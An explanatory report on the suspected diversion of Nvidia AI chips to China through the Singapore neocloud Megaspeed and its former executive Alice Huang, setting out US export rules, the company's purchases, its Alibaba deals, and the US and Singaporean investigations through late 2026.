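# Alice Huang, Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of Nvidia AI chips to China and Huawei

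## US export rules on AI chips and the parties to the case

Megaspeed International is a Singapore neocloud, a company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). It opened in 2023 and quickly became a large customer of Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run most of the world's AI models. It serves Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. It is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China in breach of US export controls, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Diversion means moving a controlled product from its approved buyer or location to an unauthorised one. In October and November 2026, press investigations tied the suspected diversion to a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, and to companies that serve the Chinese technology group Huawei.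 Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. By late November 2026, no outlet had reported charges against the company or Huang.

Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, is about 42 and worked in banking and investment management before she turned to chips, according to CNA's *Alice Huang, Chinese businesswoman tied to Nvidia CEO* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, is not related to her. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that he resigned in November 2026 after admitting to a relationship with her, and that Nvidia's board brought him back less than two weeks later. Press reports also place a Chinese company, Shanghai Century Litong (Century Litong), at the centre of a network of businesses with ties to Alice Huang.

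### Why the best chips need a licence

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, but training an AI model uses much the same arithmetic, and a leading model now needs tens of thousands of GPUs working together. The supply of good GPUs therefore limits who can build strong models.

The US government treats that limit as a security matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, lists the uses it fears in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026): better weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage, and disinformation. US rules cover Nvidia's chips even though the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, because their design and manufacture depend on American technology.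 The rules still apply after a chip's first sale. If a Singapore company buys servers for a site in Malaysia and later sends them to China, the law calls this a reexport, and the company needs the same US permission that Nvidia would have needed to ship them to China directly.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its new H100 chip or the older A100 to China. BIS turned that instruction into a general rule on 7 October 2022. The rule required a licence only for chips that exceeded two limits, one on how fast a chip calculates and one on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower links, and sold them to China legally for about a year.

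BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test and judged chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The new threshold was 4,800, and lower for chips with high performance for their area. BIS also extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever they took delivery. Whether a neocloud in Singapore needs a licence can therefore depend on who owns it.

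Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, kept fast memory but calculated slowly enough to stay under the threshold. The Trump administration still required a licence to export it in April 2025, but relented in July and in August began granting licences in return for a promised 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and few sales followed.

The administration went much further with the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. President Donald Trump said in December 2025 that he would let approved Chinese customers buy it, and BIS changed the rules on 15 January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. BIS had previously applied a presumption of denial, rejecting applications unless the applicant could show an exceptional case. It now reviews applications case by case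 for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, but Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, exceeds them. According to Nvidia's published specifications, each Blackwell chip in a GB200 system has a TPP of about 40,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second.

Under the January rule, an independent American laboratory must test the chips in the United States, the exporter must certify that the exports will not delay deliveries to American customers, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. The chips are also subject to a 25 per cent tariff when they pass through the United States. Two exclusions directly affect neoclouds in Southeast Asia. The relaxation covers only exports from the United States, so a company that moves an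 H200 from Malaysia to China still faces the presumption of denial. A Chinese-owned company that wants the chips delivered outside China faces the same presumption.

| Chip | What it is | Shipment to China before 15 January 2026 | Shipment to China since 15 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia's Hopper generation, on sale since 2022 | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Licence needed; case-by-case review if the chip comes from the United States and meets the conditions, otherwise presumption of denial |
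| H200 | Hopper chip with more and faster memory, on sale since 2024 | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Same as the H100; Nvidia sold some under licence in 2026 and had stopped by 17 November |
| GB200 | First Blackwell system, which pairs Blackwell chips with Nvidia's Grace processors | Licence needed, presumption of denial | No change |
| GB300 | Later Blackwell system, on sale since 2025 | Licence needed, presumption of denial | No change |

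Nvidia sells many of its GB200 and GB300 chips as NVL72 racks, cabinets that each join 72 Blackwell chips and 36 Grace processors into one machine. It has never been legal to ship a Blackwell system to China without a US licence. An H200 found in a Chinese data centre in late 2026 could have arrived lawfully, so someone would have to trace the sale to know whether it did. It would be much harder to find a lawful explanation for a GB300 rack there.

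Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the H200 decision in a bureau statement, saying that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Sales did not begin for months, and in mid-May 2026 Semafor reported that Nvidia had yet to sell a single H200 to China under the new policy. Washington cleared ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing held back imports because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the obstacle for those chips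 was Chinese policy.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running the company in Jensen Huang's absence, told investors that the shipments had stopped and that Nvidia's forecast included no more of them, but she gave no reason.

### The Entity List and end-use checks

The chip rules depend on what the product is and where it is going. BIS also controls exports by recipient through the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a US licence to receive products covered by US export rules. For many of these parties, the requirement applies to every such product, including ordinary office computers, and BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence. A committee of officials from several departments can add a party if it has reasonable cause to believe that the party has acted against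 US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is far lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and a listing does not establish that the party broke the law. BIS moved to add Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, as Revell reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

A listed company's subsidiaries are mostly outside the restriction unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names them too, so a corporate group can trade more freely than its listed members. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the restriction to any company in which listed parties hold half or more of the shares, but it suspended the rule that November. A second BIS notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), extends the suspension until 10 January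 2027.

Officials can make an end-use check, which is a site visit to find out whether exported goods stayed where the buyer said they would. US and Singaporean officials checked Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), a digest of news reports. A visit can confirm that the machines are on site that day, but it provides little evidence of where they go afterwards. Inspectors also cannot be sure that the machines are the ones listed in the export papers unless they compare serial numbers.

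### Diversion and remote access

A Chinese company can get restricted computing power by having the chips brought into China. Doing this without a licence has been illegal under US law for the H100 since 2022, and for the H200 and Blackwell chips since Nvidia began selling them.

The other route is remote access, in which the chips stay in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and the Chinese company rents time on them over a network. Until 19 November 2026 US export rules generally allowed this. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, and confirmed that position in 2014. The reasoning was that nothing crosses a border when a customer sends work to a machine and gets results back. But BIS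 warned in May 2025 that providers could need a licence if they knew the work would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Michael Lawler, a Republican representative from New York, told colleagues that this gap in the rules gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, the Associated Press reported, and the House passed his bill to close it.

For most of the period in which Megaspeed was buying, a company without a Chinese parent could take delivery of Nvidia's best chips in Singapore or Malaysia without a US licence and rent them to Chinese customers. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

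The remote-access rule that BIS published on 19 November 2026 changed both halves of that arrangement. Exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies a significant volume of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, counted across linked sites. That is about 760 H200s, or little more than four NVL72 racks of GB200 chips, which is small by industry standards. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the recipient belongs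 to an American company.

The rule includes statements on whether earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely were legal, but Morrison Foerster calls those statements contestable. The published opinions of 2009 and 2014 favour the operators. They would be less help to an operator whose ultimate parent was Chinese, because such a company already needed a licence to receive the chips.

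According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), leading Chinese AI models show signs of training on Blackwell chips, but export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens says the training may have taken place in data centres outside China. Proof that a Chinese company used Megaspeed's chips would therefore not be enough to show diversion without evidence that the hardware moved, because the company could have rented the chips lawfully.

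### Huawei's position

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, after US prosecutors accused it of evading sanctions on Iran. In 2020 BIS extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology, which cut the company off from TSMC. Supplying Nvidia chips to Huawei without a licence would therefore breach a restriction on the recipient as well as the one on the product. The rule allowing H200 exports to China does not change this, because the exporter must certify that no end-user control prohibits the sale, and the Chinese buyer must screen its remote customers to keep prohibited parties out.

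Huawei is also China's leading designer of AI chips and Nvidia's main rival there. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) report that Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, delivers about half the computing performance of an H100 and a seventh of that of the B300, the chip inside a GB300 system. They estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against roughly 6 million for Nvidia, and put its total output of computing power at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030, partly because export controls deny its manufacturing partner the machines needed to make denser chips.

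Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack so that any two can exchange data at full speed. Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips, in which distant chips communicate more slowly than neighbouring ones, as Somala and Bye explain. Nvidia racks would be worth more to Huawei than to an ordinary Chinese customer because they would supply computing power that Huawei cannot yet make in quantity, and its engineers could study the design that their own systems have to compete with.

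## How Megaspeed became a large Nvidia customer, 2023 to mid-2025

### A dormant games company takes a new name

Megaspeed began in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of the Chinese games company 7Road, and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters explainer that draws on business filings. CNN's investigation of 14 November 2026, as relayed by Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026), describes an inactive gaming subsidiary that became one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips within three years. "Inactive" seems fair, since the company had assets of $75 in 2022, according to Tatlow and Feng's *Megaspeed's megafast money* (2026), which cites Hong Kong media reports of Singapore government records.

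7Road had Chinese state investment. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) traced its owners to the Chinese central government and several local governments. Ganguly's *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (2026) also used corporate records to connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. State funds hold shares in many Chinese technology companies, so these holdings do not show that officials directed what Megaspeed later did. They matter mainly because of the US rule on Chinese parent companies.

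7Road split off the Singapore operation in 2023. Megaspeed's sole owner is now Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October of that year. Tan Yong Peng, a Singapore citizen, became Swiftdata's director on 31 October and joined Megaspeed's board less than two weeks later. The New York Times, which calls him James Tan, reported that he owned the shell company that owned Megaspeed and lived in Shanghai. Its reporters traced the shell company's address to an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach him.

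In the same month, October 2023, BIS extended its licence requirement to companies with a Chinese parent. The filings include no reason for the change of ownership, and the timing may be a coincidence. But if 7Road had still owned Megaspeed, Megaspeed would have needed a US licence for nearly everything it later bought.

Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of the company's creation in 2023, according to Bloomberg (2026). Megaspeed calls itself an Nvidia Cloud Partner on its website, and Bloomberg may be referring to that status. If the four days run from the change of name in March, Nvidia approved Megaspeed about seven months before the company's present owner existed. Nvidia also had less reason to ask about a Chinese parent in March 2023 than after October.

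According to company filings reported by AsiaOne, Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. Its after-tax loss grew from $21,283 to $20 million. Bloomberg describes Megaspeed as Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia by the end of this rise.

### Alice Huang's career and her role at the company

A former employer's biography of Alice Huang lists early jobs as a television reporter for Chinese state media and as a private banker. The New York Times could not confirm either job, but CNA reported that fund industry records support the account that she worked in banking and investment.

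Her years in investment are better documented. *Alice Huang's Rise* (Zhou, 2026) traces her start to Hexi Investment, a Shanghai private equity firm founded by Kang Wei, a well-known market strategist who had run a mutual fund company at 33. Hexi moved from trading shares to buying control of listed companies, then to mergers of games companies, and then to data centres. Many of these deals involved the same investors and partnerships, as well as 7Road and a larger Chinese games group, Century Huatong. This fits The New York Times's finding that, before Megaspeed, she was executive director of a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road.

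She was therefore in the data-centre business well before 2023. The Chinese finance columnist 李丹Fintalk (2026) writes in *黄乐，和她在国内的千亿算力局* that in March 2020 Shanghai's Songjiang district agreed with the internet company Tencent to build a computing centre for about 45 billion yuan (over $6 billion). Hexi and the district's state investors had set up the company that built and ran it. Later that year Century Huatong, together with 7Road and another games company, raised more than 9 billion yuan and took control of the operator.

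In 2021 Century Huatong and an investment company linked to Alice Huang founded a data-centre business. Between 2022 and 2024 the business signed agreements with the Chinese local governments of Wuhu, Liangshan and Yancheng for projects with a combined announced cost of almost 74 billion yuan. Such figures are often aspirational, and none of the three sites was running at full capacity in November 2026. A Shanghai company called Kezhan supplied the sites with server rooms and racks. Kezhan opened in February 2023, a month before Megaspeed took its name, and people who spoke to the Chinese financial magazine Caixin named Huang as Kezhan's real controller. In 2025 she gained a controlling stake in Kezhan through her company NeXPower Japan.

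Caixin's *黄乐的算力生意 从75美元到29亿美元再到千亿* (2026) describes Huang's Chinese and Southeast Asian businesses as a single expansion, carried out in two or three years after she moved from finance into computing centres. That background partly explains Megaspeed's growth, since she already knew how to finance and equip a data centre. It also means she had interests in Chinese data centres while Megaspeed was buying chips that nobody could lawfully send to China without a licence.

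Alice Huang was in charge when Megaspeed took its new name, according to Caixin's *康伟与黄乐的算力帝国崩塌 鸠占鹊巢后前景几何* (2026). The corporate paperwork lists her as managing director for only eight months, until November 2023, but she kept acting for the company afterwards. In June 2024 she joined Jensen Huang and other Nvidia customers at a bar in Taipei as a Megaspeed executive. In May 2025 she and Jensen Huang attended a business dinner there with other AI suppliers. She was still chief executive when officials interviewed her in June 2025.

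Megaspeed maintains that Alice Huang has had no role since August 2025. Constantin (2026), in *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*, reports that statement alongside the Singapore government's view that she had downplayed her role. A human resources manager at the Singapore office told The New York Times that she had stepped down to attend to other businesses. Someone relying on the company's filings alone would have concluded that she left before Megaspeed bought most of its chips.

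### One shipment from California to Malaysia

Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs to manufacturers that build them into servers. Megaspeed's main supplier was one of them, Aivres Systems of San Jose, California. The data company WireScreen identifies Aivres as the US subsidiary of Inspur, one of China's largest server makers. BIS put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 for acquiring American technology to support China's military.

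Speedmatrix, the subsidiary that Megaspeed set up in Malaysia in early 2024, received the machines. According to a customs entry published by The New York Times, Aivres sent Speedmatrix a consignment of servers with Nvidia H800 chips by air from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur on 27 June 2024, at a declared value of $25,416,423. In Megaspeed's own records, a similar H800 order cost about $253,000 a unit, so the consignment probably held around 100 servers.

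The H800 was an odd choice because Nvidia had made it for the Chinese market. The October 2023 rule then closed that market to the chip, so a buyer in Malaysia may have picked up stock that Nvidia's partners could no longer sell to its intended customers. The model alone is not evidence that the servers were going to China.

Reporters who went to the delivery address found a run-down shopfront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign. Nobody was inside, and employees of the law firm next door said they rarely saw anyone there. Speedmatrix also had an office on the upper floors of a shopping mall in Johor, the Malaysian state nearest Singapore, with fingerprint scanners on the doors. An administrator who came out for lunch said she was not clear on what the company did.

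From there the hardware went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. The Malaysian sites included two large ones in Johor, Sedenak Tech Park and Nusajaya Tech Park. Reuters obtained internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the biggest. In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded an $897 million agreement with YTL DC South for 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity over seven years, which required a $300 million bank guarantee. Three smaller Malaysian leases, with Bridge Data Centres, GDS and Brightray Science, totalled $241 million. The records also cover a project in Indonesia and 85 racks of GB200 servers that the company planned to install in Bangkok in April 2025.

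An NVL72 rack draws about 130 kilowatts, so 96 megawatts could run several hundred of them. A company that only meant to pass servers on to China would have had little use for that much power. This makes the leases some of the best evidence that Megaspeed intended to run a cloud business, though Reuters could not establish which of the agreements it carried out.

### How much Speedmatrix imported

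The first public count came from Malaysian import records that The New York Times obtained through the trade data platform ImportGenius. Between June 2024 and June 2025, Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion. About half of that arrived in the first three months, and Aivres supplied most of the total. Megaspeed was a very large customer for its region but accounted for a small share of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales, which were roughly $115 billion a year at the time.

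Later press reports put the company's imports at $4.6 billion or more and roughly 136,000 GPUs. That is about $34,000 per GPU.

These numbers can be checked against what Megaspeed agreed to pay, according to its internal records. The table below shows Speedmatrix's largest listed orders from Aivres, as reported by The Straits Times. The last column divides each order's value by its quantity.

| Equipment | Quantity | Value | Value per unit |
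|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 2,362 | $578 million | about $245,000 |
| H100 servers | 1,088 | $265 million | about $244,000 |
| H200 servers | 2,248 | $547 million | about $243,000 |
| H200 servers | 816, later 818 | about $199 million | about $244,000 |
| GB300 "computing modules" (July 2025) | 249 | $804 million, plus $136 million for components | about $3.2 million, or $3.8 million with components |

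The four Hopper orders total about $1.6 billion, the same order of magnitude as the customs total for the year to June 2025. A standard server of this type holds eight GPUs, so Speedmatrix was paying around $30,500 for each H100 or H200 in a server. Blackwell chips cost more, so an average of $34,000 across both generations is plausible. Because the customs declarations and internal contract approvals come from different sources, their rough agreement makes large-scale fabrication in either unlikely.

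By late July 2025 Megaspeed's imports of advanced chips had stopped, although Morgan Stanley had projected that it would buy as much as $3.2 billion of Nvidia's most powerful computers over the following year. Megaspeed was still signing large contracts when deliveries stopped, including the $940 million GB300 purchase that July. Nvidia confirmed in October 2025 that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, but did not explain why.

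### Alibaba's money

In October 2025 The New York Times could not determine where Megaspeed's billions had come from. Swiftdata had no visible wealth, and the filings record only $10 million of cash from financing in 2023. The 2024 cash flow statement shows only $844,555 going into investments, though assets grew by almost $3 billion that year. Megaspeed also made a loss in 2024, so the growth probably came from money it owed to others, such as customer deposits or supplier credit.

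Megaspeed's internal records repeatedly list Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, as a buyer of computing services. Washington later blacklisted both Apex and Megaspeed. Two entries from March 2025 cover 615 systems for $2.12 billion and 440 systems for $1.52 billion, both as amendments to a contract that runs to March 2028. The Straits Times describes both sums as refundable deposits, but Reuters' main article, published by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), calls the second an order. Reuters had also reported that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia.

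Both March entries work out to about $3.45 million per system, close to what Speedmatrix agreed to pay Aivres for each GB300 unit a few months later. If the systems were similar, Alibaba was providing most or all of the purchase price before it used the machines.

Some of the quantities match too. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers from Aivres, and Apex has a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules. Another of the listed Alibaba agreements, worth $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity, due by 28 February 2026. (A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second.) By Nvidia's published figures, an NVL72 rack performs about 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers. The July order was for 249 GB300 units, and 249 times 180 is exactly 44,820. So the 249 "modules" were almost certainly whole racks, containing nearly 18,000 Blackwell chips in total, and Megaspeed appears to have ordered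 them with Alibaba's contract in mind.

Press reports also describe a loan from Alibaba's Singapore arm secured on Speedmatrix's business. If the loan were not repaid, Alibaba would have a claim on Speedmatrix's assets, presumably its servers and customer contracts. The terms of the loan are not public. The intra-group loans that The Straits Times mentions involve Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary.

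The $13.3 billion total in the internal records is a poor measure of the company's size because it adds together deposits, amendments, loans and overlapping transactions, including about $300 million of cloud-service agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. The regular business was much smaller. In late 2024, Apex was signing monthly computing agreements worth $14 million to $16 million each, a rate of about $180 million a year.

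Little is known about other customers, though the human resources manager in Singapore said most of the company's clients were Chinese. The documents do not show who finally used the computing power, including whether Alibaba resold any of it.

### Which steps were lawful

Individually, most of these transactions broke no obvious rule. Nvidia could sell to Aivres because Inspur's listing did not cover an American subsidiary, and legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres could buy Nvidia chips freely. (In December 2026 Nvidia said it had no plans to supply Aivres and was finishing a review of the company, according to AsiaOne.) Aivres could ship to Malaysia without a US licence as long as the recipient had no Chinese parent. Megaspeed could then rent the machines to Alibaba over a network, because the remote-access rule was still more than a year away.

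Megaspeed's ownership is the weakest point in that reasoning. Nvidia's compliance staff concluded that a company outside China owned and ran Megaspeed and that it had no Chinese shareholders. That was correct on paper, but the owner was a shell company, its director lived in Shanghai, and the human resources manager said that most of the other directors were in China and seldom visited. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, told The New York Times that the ownership claims and possible ties to sanctioned companies were among "many red flags" that Nvidia should have acted on. None of this proves that 7Road or anyone else in China kept control after 2023. Investigators would need to know who gave Tan his instructions and who would have received the profits to establish that.

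Another question is whether Megaspeed was buying chips on behalf of a Chinese company. US rules from 2023 were meant to stop others from acquiring restricted chips for Chinese firms, and The New York Times noted that this could make an otherwise lawful cloud arrangement unlawful. Alibaba's deposits matter here because a supplier looks more like a purchasing agent than an independent cloud company when a customer pays roughly the full price of the hardware in advance and the supplier orders the same number of machines. But cloud companies often ask large customers for money up front, because few lenders will finance billions of dollars' worth of chips without a committed user. The deposits were also refundable, and Megaspeed took on the leases itself. A court would want to know who bore the losses if the machines stood idle, and who kept the machines when the contract ended. Alibaba's statement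 that Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions responds to a different allegation.

Diversion would have been illegal regardless of the ownership and the contracts. AsiaOne reports that the internal records do not show any hardware reaching China, and the import records end in Malaysia. Megaspeed has said throughout that it complies with US export controls. The suspicion that machines moved on from Johor arose from conditions at the sites. In September 2024, a BIS official visited Sedenak Tech Park because of the scale of Megaspeed's purchases, and Nvidia equipment there was still in its boxes.

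## The first investigations and Nvidia's answers, 2024 to September 2026

### The official chronology

Unopened boxes worry export inspectors because a company can show the goods to an official and then ship them elsewhere. The boxes at Sedenak may also have been unopened for an ordinary reason, since Speedmatrix was still in its first months of heavy imports and servers can wait a long time for racks, power and cooling. Three people familiar with the visit told The New York Times that US officials suspected some chips had gone on to China but had no conclusive evidence.

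The US government published its own account in a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) on 17 November 2026. They say Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, after it noticed suspicious activity while monitoring chip exports. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. (The indirect sales, through Aivres and other server makers, were the important ones.) In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

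In December 2024, before the records request, Commerce had asked Nvidia more broadly to find out how its products had reached China over the previous year, according to Reuters' *US asks Nvidia to investigate how its chips ended up in China*, which relays a report by The Information. Nvidia in turn asked the server makers Supermicro and Dell to spot-check their customers in Southeast Asia.

Jensen Huang explained the "no sell" decision in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported no evidence of diversion, but some equipment was in boxes awaiting installation. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of those boxes. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang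 learned of the decision later and could not recall when. Senator Mike Rounds asked when Nvidia had told Commerce that it had stopped selling, and Jensen Huang said he did not know.

The answer to Rounds's question would matter to investigators because a customer's refusal to open its boxes, nine months after a US official had worried about boxes at one of its sites, is a much better lead than a high volume of purchases. If Nvidia told Commerce about the refusal in June 2025, the department had that information in time for the end-use check.

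The "no sell" decision did not stop deliveries at once. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia hardware after Nvidia says it cut the company off. The $787 million is close to the $804 million that Speedmatrix agreed to pay Aivres for GB300 racks in July 2025, so Aivres may have filled that order from chips it already held. When most Nvidia chips reach customers through server makers, Nvidia's refusal to sell to a customer works only if the server makers also refuse.

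### What Singapore found

Singapore was already investigating Megaspeed when the Americans arrived. Its police and customs service began investigating several companies in February 2025 over suspected false declarations in server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The servers had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations.

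The ministry dates the end-use check to 24 June 2025 and describes it differently from the US departments. It says that BIS carried out a "voluntary" check with Alice Huang present, and that the Singapore police interviewed her separately that day as part of their own case. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so the American agents presumably saw what Megaspeed agreed to show them. Neither government has published what the agents found.

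The two countries' officials also disagree about when Singapore first heard of the American suspicions. The ministry says it first learned of US interest in Megaspeed through the June check. The people who described the September 2024 visit to The New York Times said US officials had raised their concerns with Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia afterwards. Perhaps the earlier warning went to a different part of Singapore's government, or was too general for anyone to connect with Megaspeed. If Nvidia got a warning in late 2024, it kept Megaspeed as a customer for at least another six months.

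On 24 June the police also impounded Alice Huang's passport, because she did not live in Singapore and they wanted her to remain available. She went without it for eight months. Constantin reports that Megaspeed gives 30 August 2025 as the date she officially left the company, which was during the police investigation.

In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to establish that she had committed an offence over the declarations, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, which in Singapore takes the place of a prosecution, and barred her from re-entering the country. She got her passport back on 26 February and left the same day. The police had not investigated her for espionage. Their case against Megaspeed and six other people remains open, and none of the six has been in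 Singapore since the investigation began.

The ministry calls Alice Huang one of Megaspeed's key controllers, as well as its chief executive and chairperson at the time. This bears on Nvidia as well, because Nvidia had cleared Megaspeed by looking at its shareholders, and she does not appear among them. Stanciuc reports that an Nvidia lawyer told a White House official that she was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she made out. The Singapore police, however, believed she was more important than she admitted. Their view carries more weight because they had interviewed her and could compare her answers with other evidence, though they have not published that evidence.

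The police say they could not establish where the servers went without records from other countries. They particularly wanted information from Supermicro, an American company, but it cooperated only to a limited extent. Singapore asked the US authorities for help at a meeting on 7 July 2025, and from September it repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. By November 2026 it had received little. US prosecutors were building their own case around Supermicro. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to export about $510 million of servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China, according to a senators' letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website. The ministry mentions no explanation from the American side, though prosecutors are often reluctant to share evidence in a live case. The lack of evidence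 against Alice Huang is therefore partly due to how little Singapore could obtain from abroad.

### Did Commerce pause its inquiry?

On 9 November 2026 The New York Times reported that the Commerce investigation had stopped suddenly late in 2025, after Nvidia's general counsel, Teter, contacted the agents working on it. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reproduces a long passage of the report. Teter emailed the agents in August 2025 to ask about the Megaspeed inquiry. Companies' lawyers do speak to investigators about cases that involve them, so the email alone was unremarkable. The agents were alarmed because Teter wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS and the agents' superior, had given Nvidia permission to contact them.

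The agents declined to meet Nvidia and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official said Kessler told them to keep handling the case strictly by the book (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). But some officials thought Kessler's contact with Nvidia had broken procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work, and the case moved to Justice.

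According to the article's sources, officials moved the case to protect it from any claim of improper influence, and it ended up with prosecutors who can bring criminal charges. That outcome is less convenient for Nvidia than the headlines, which suggest that Nvidia got what it wanted because the inquiry stopped after it stepped in. The transfer may still have delayed the investigation, since new investigators have to learn a case, and Megaspeed faced no Commerce inquiry in the meantime.

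Two other reports are harsher on the Commerce Department. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reports that, after Nvidia's lawyer called Kessler, investigators were told to clear any contact with the company through him, and that Commerce has not said who gave the instruction. YAC News is a little-known outlet, so this needs confirmation. CBS News reported on 3 December that dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China had practically stopped in 2025. Its sources blamed interference by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others, and said frustrated investigators had begun taking cases to the FBI. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes a former official as saying that cases "died inside Commerce."

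If the Megaspeed case was one of those, investigators may have wanted it out of Commerce for reasons unrelated to Teter's email. Both explanations rely on unnamed officials, some of whom may have an interest in blaming their superiors.

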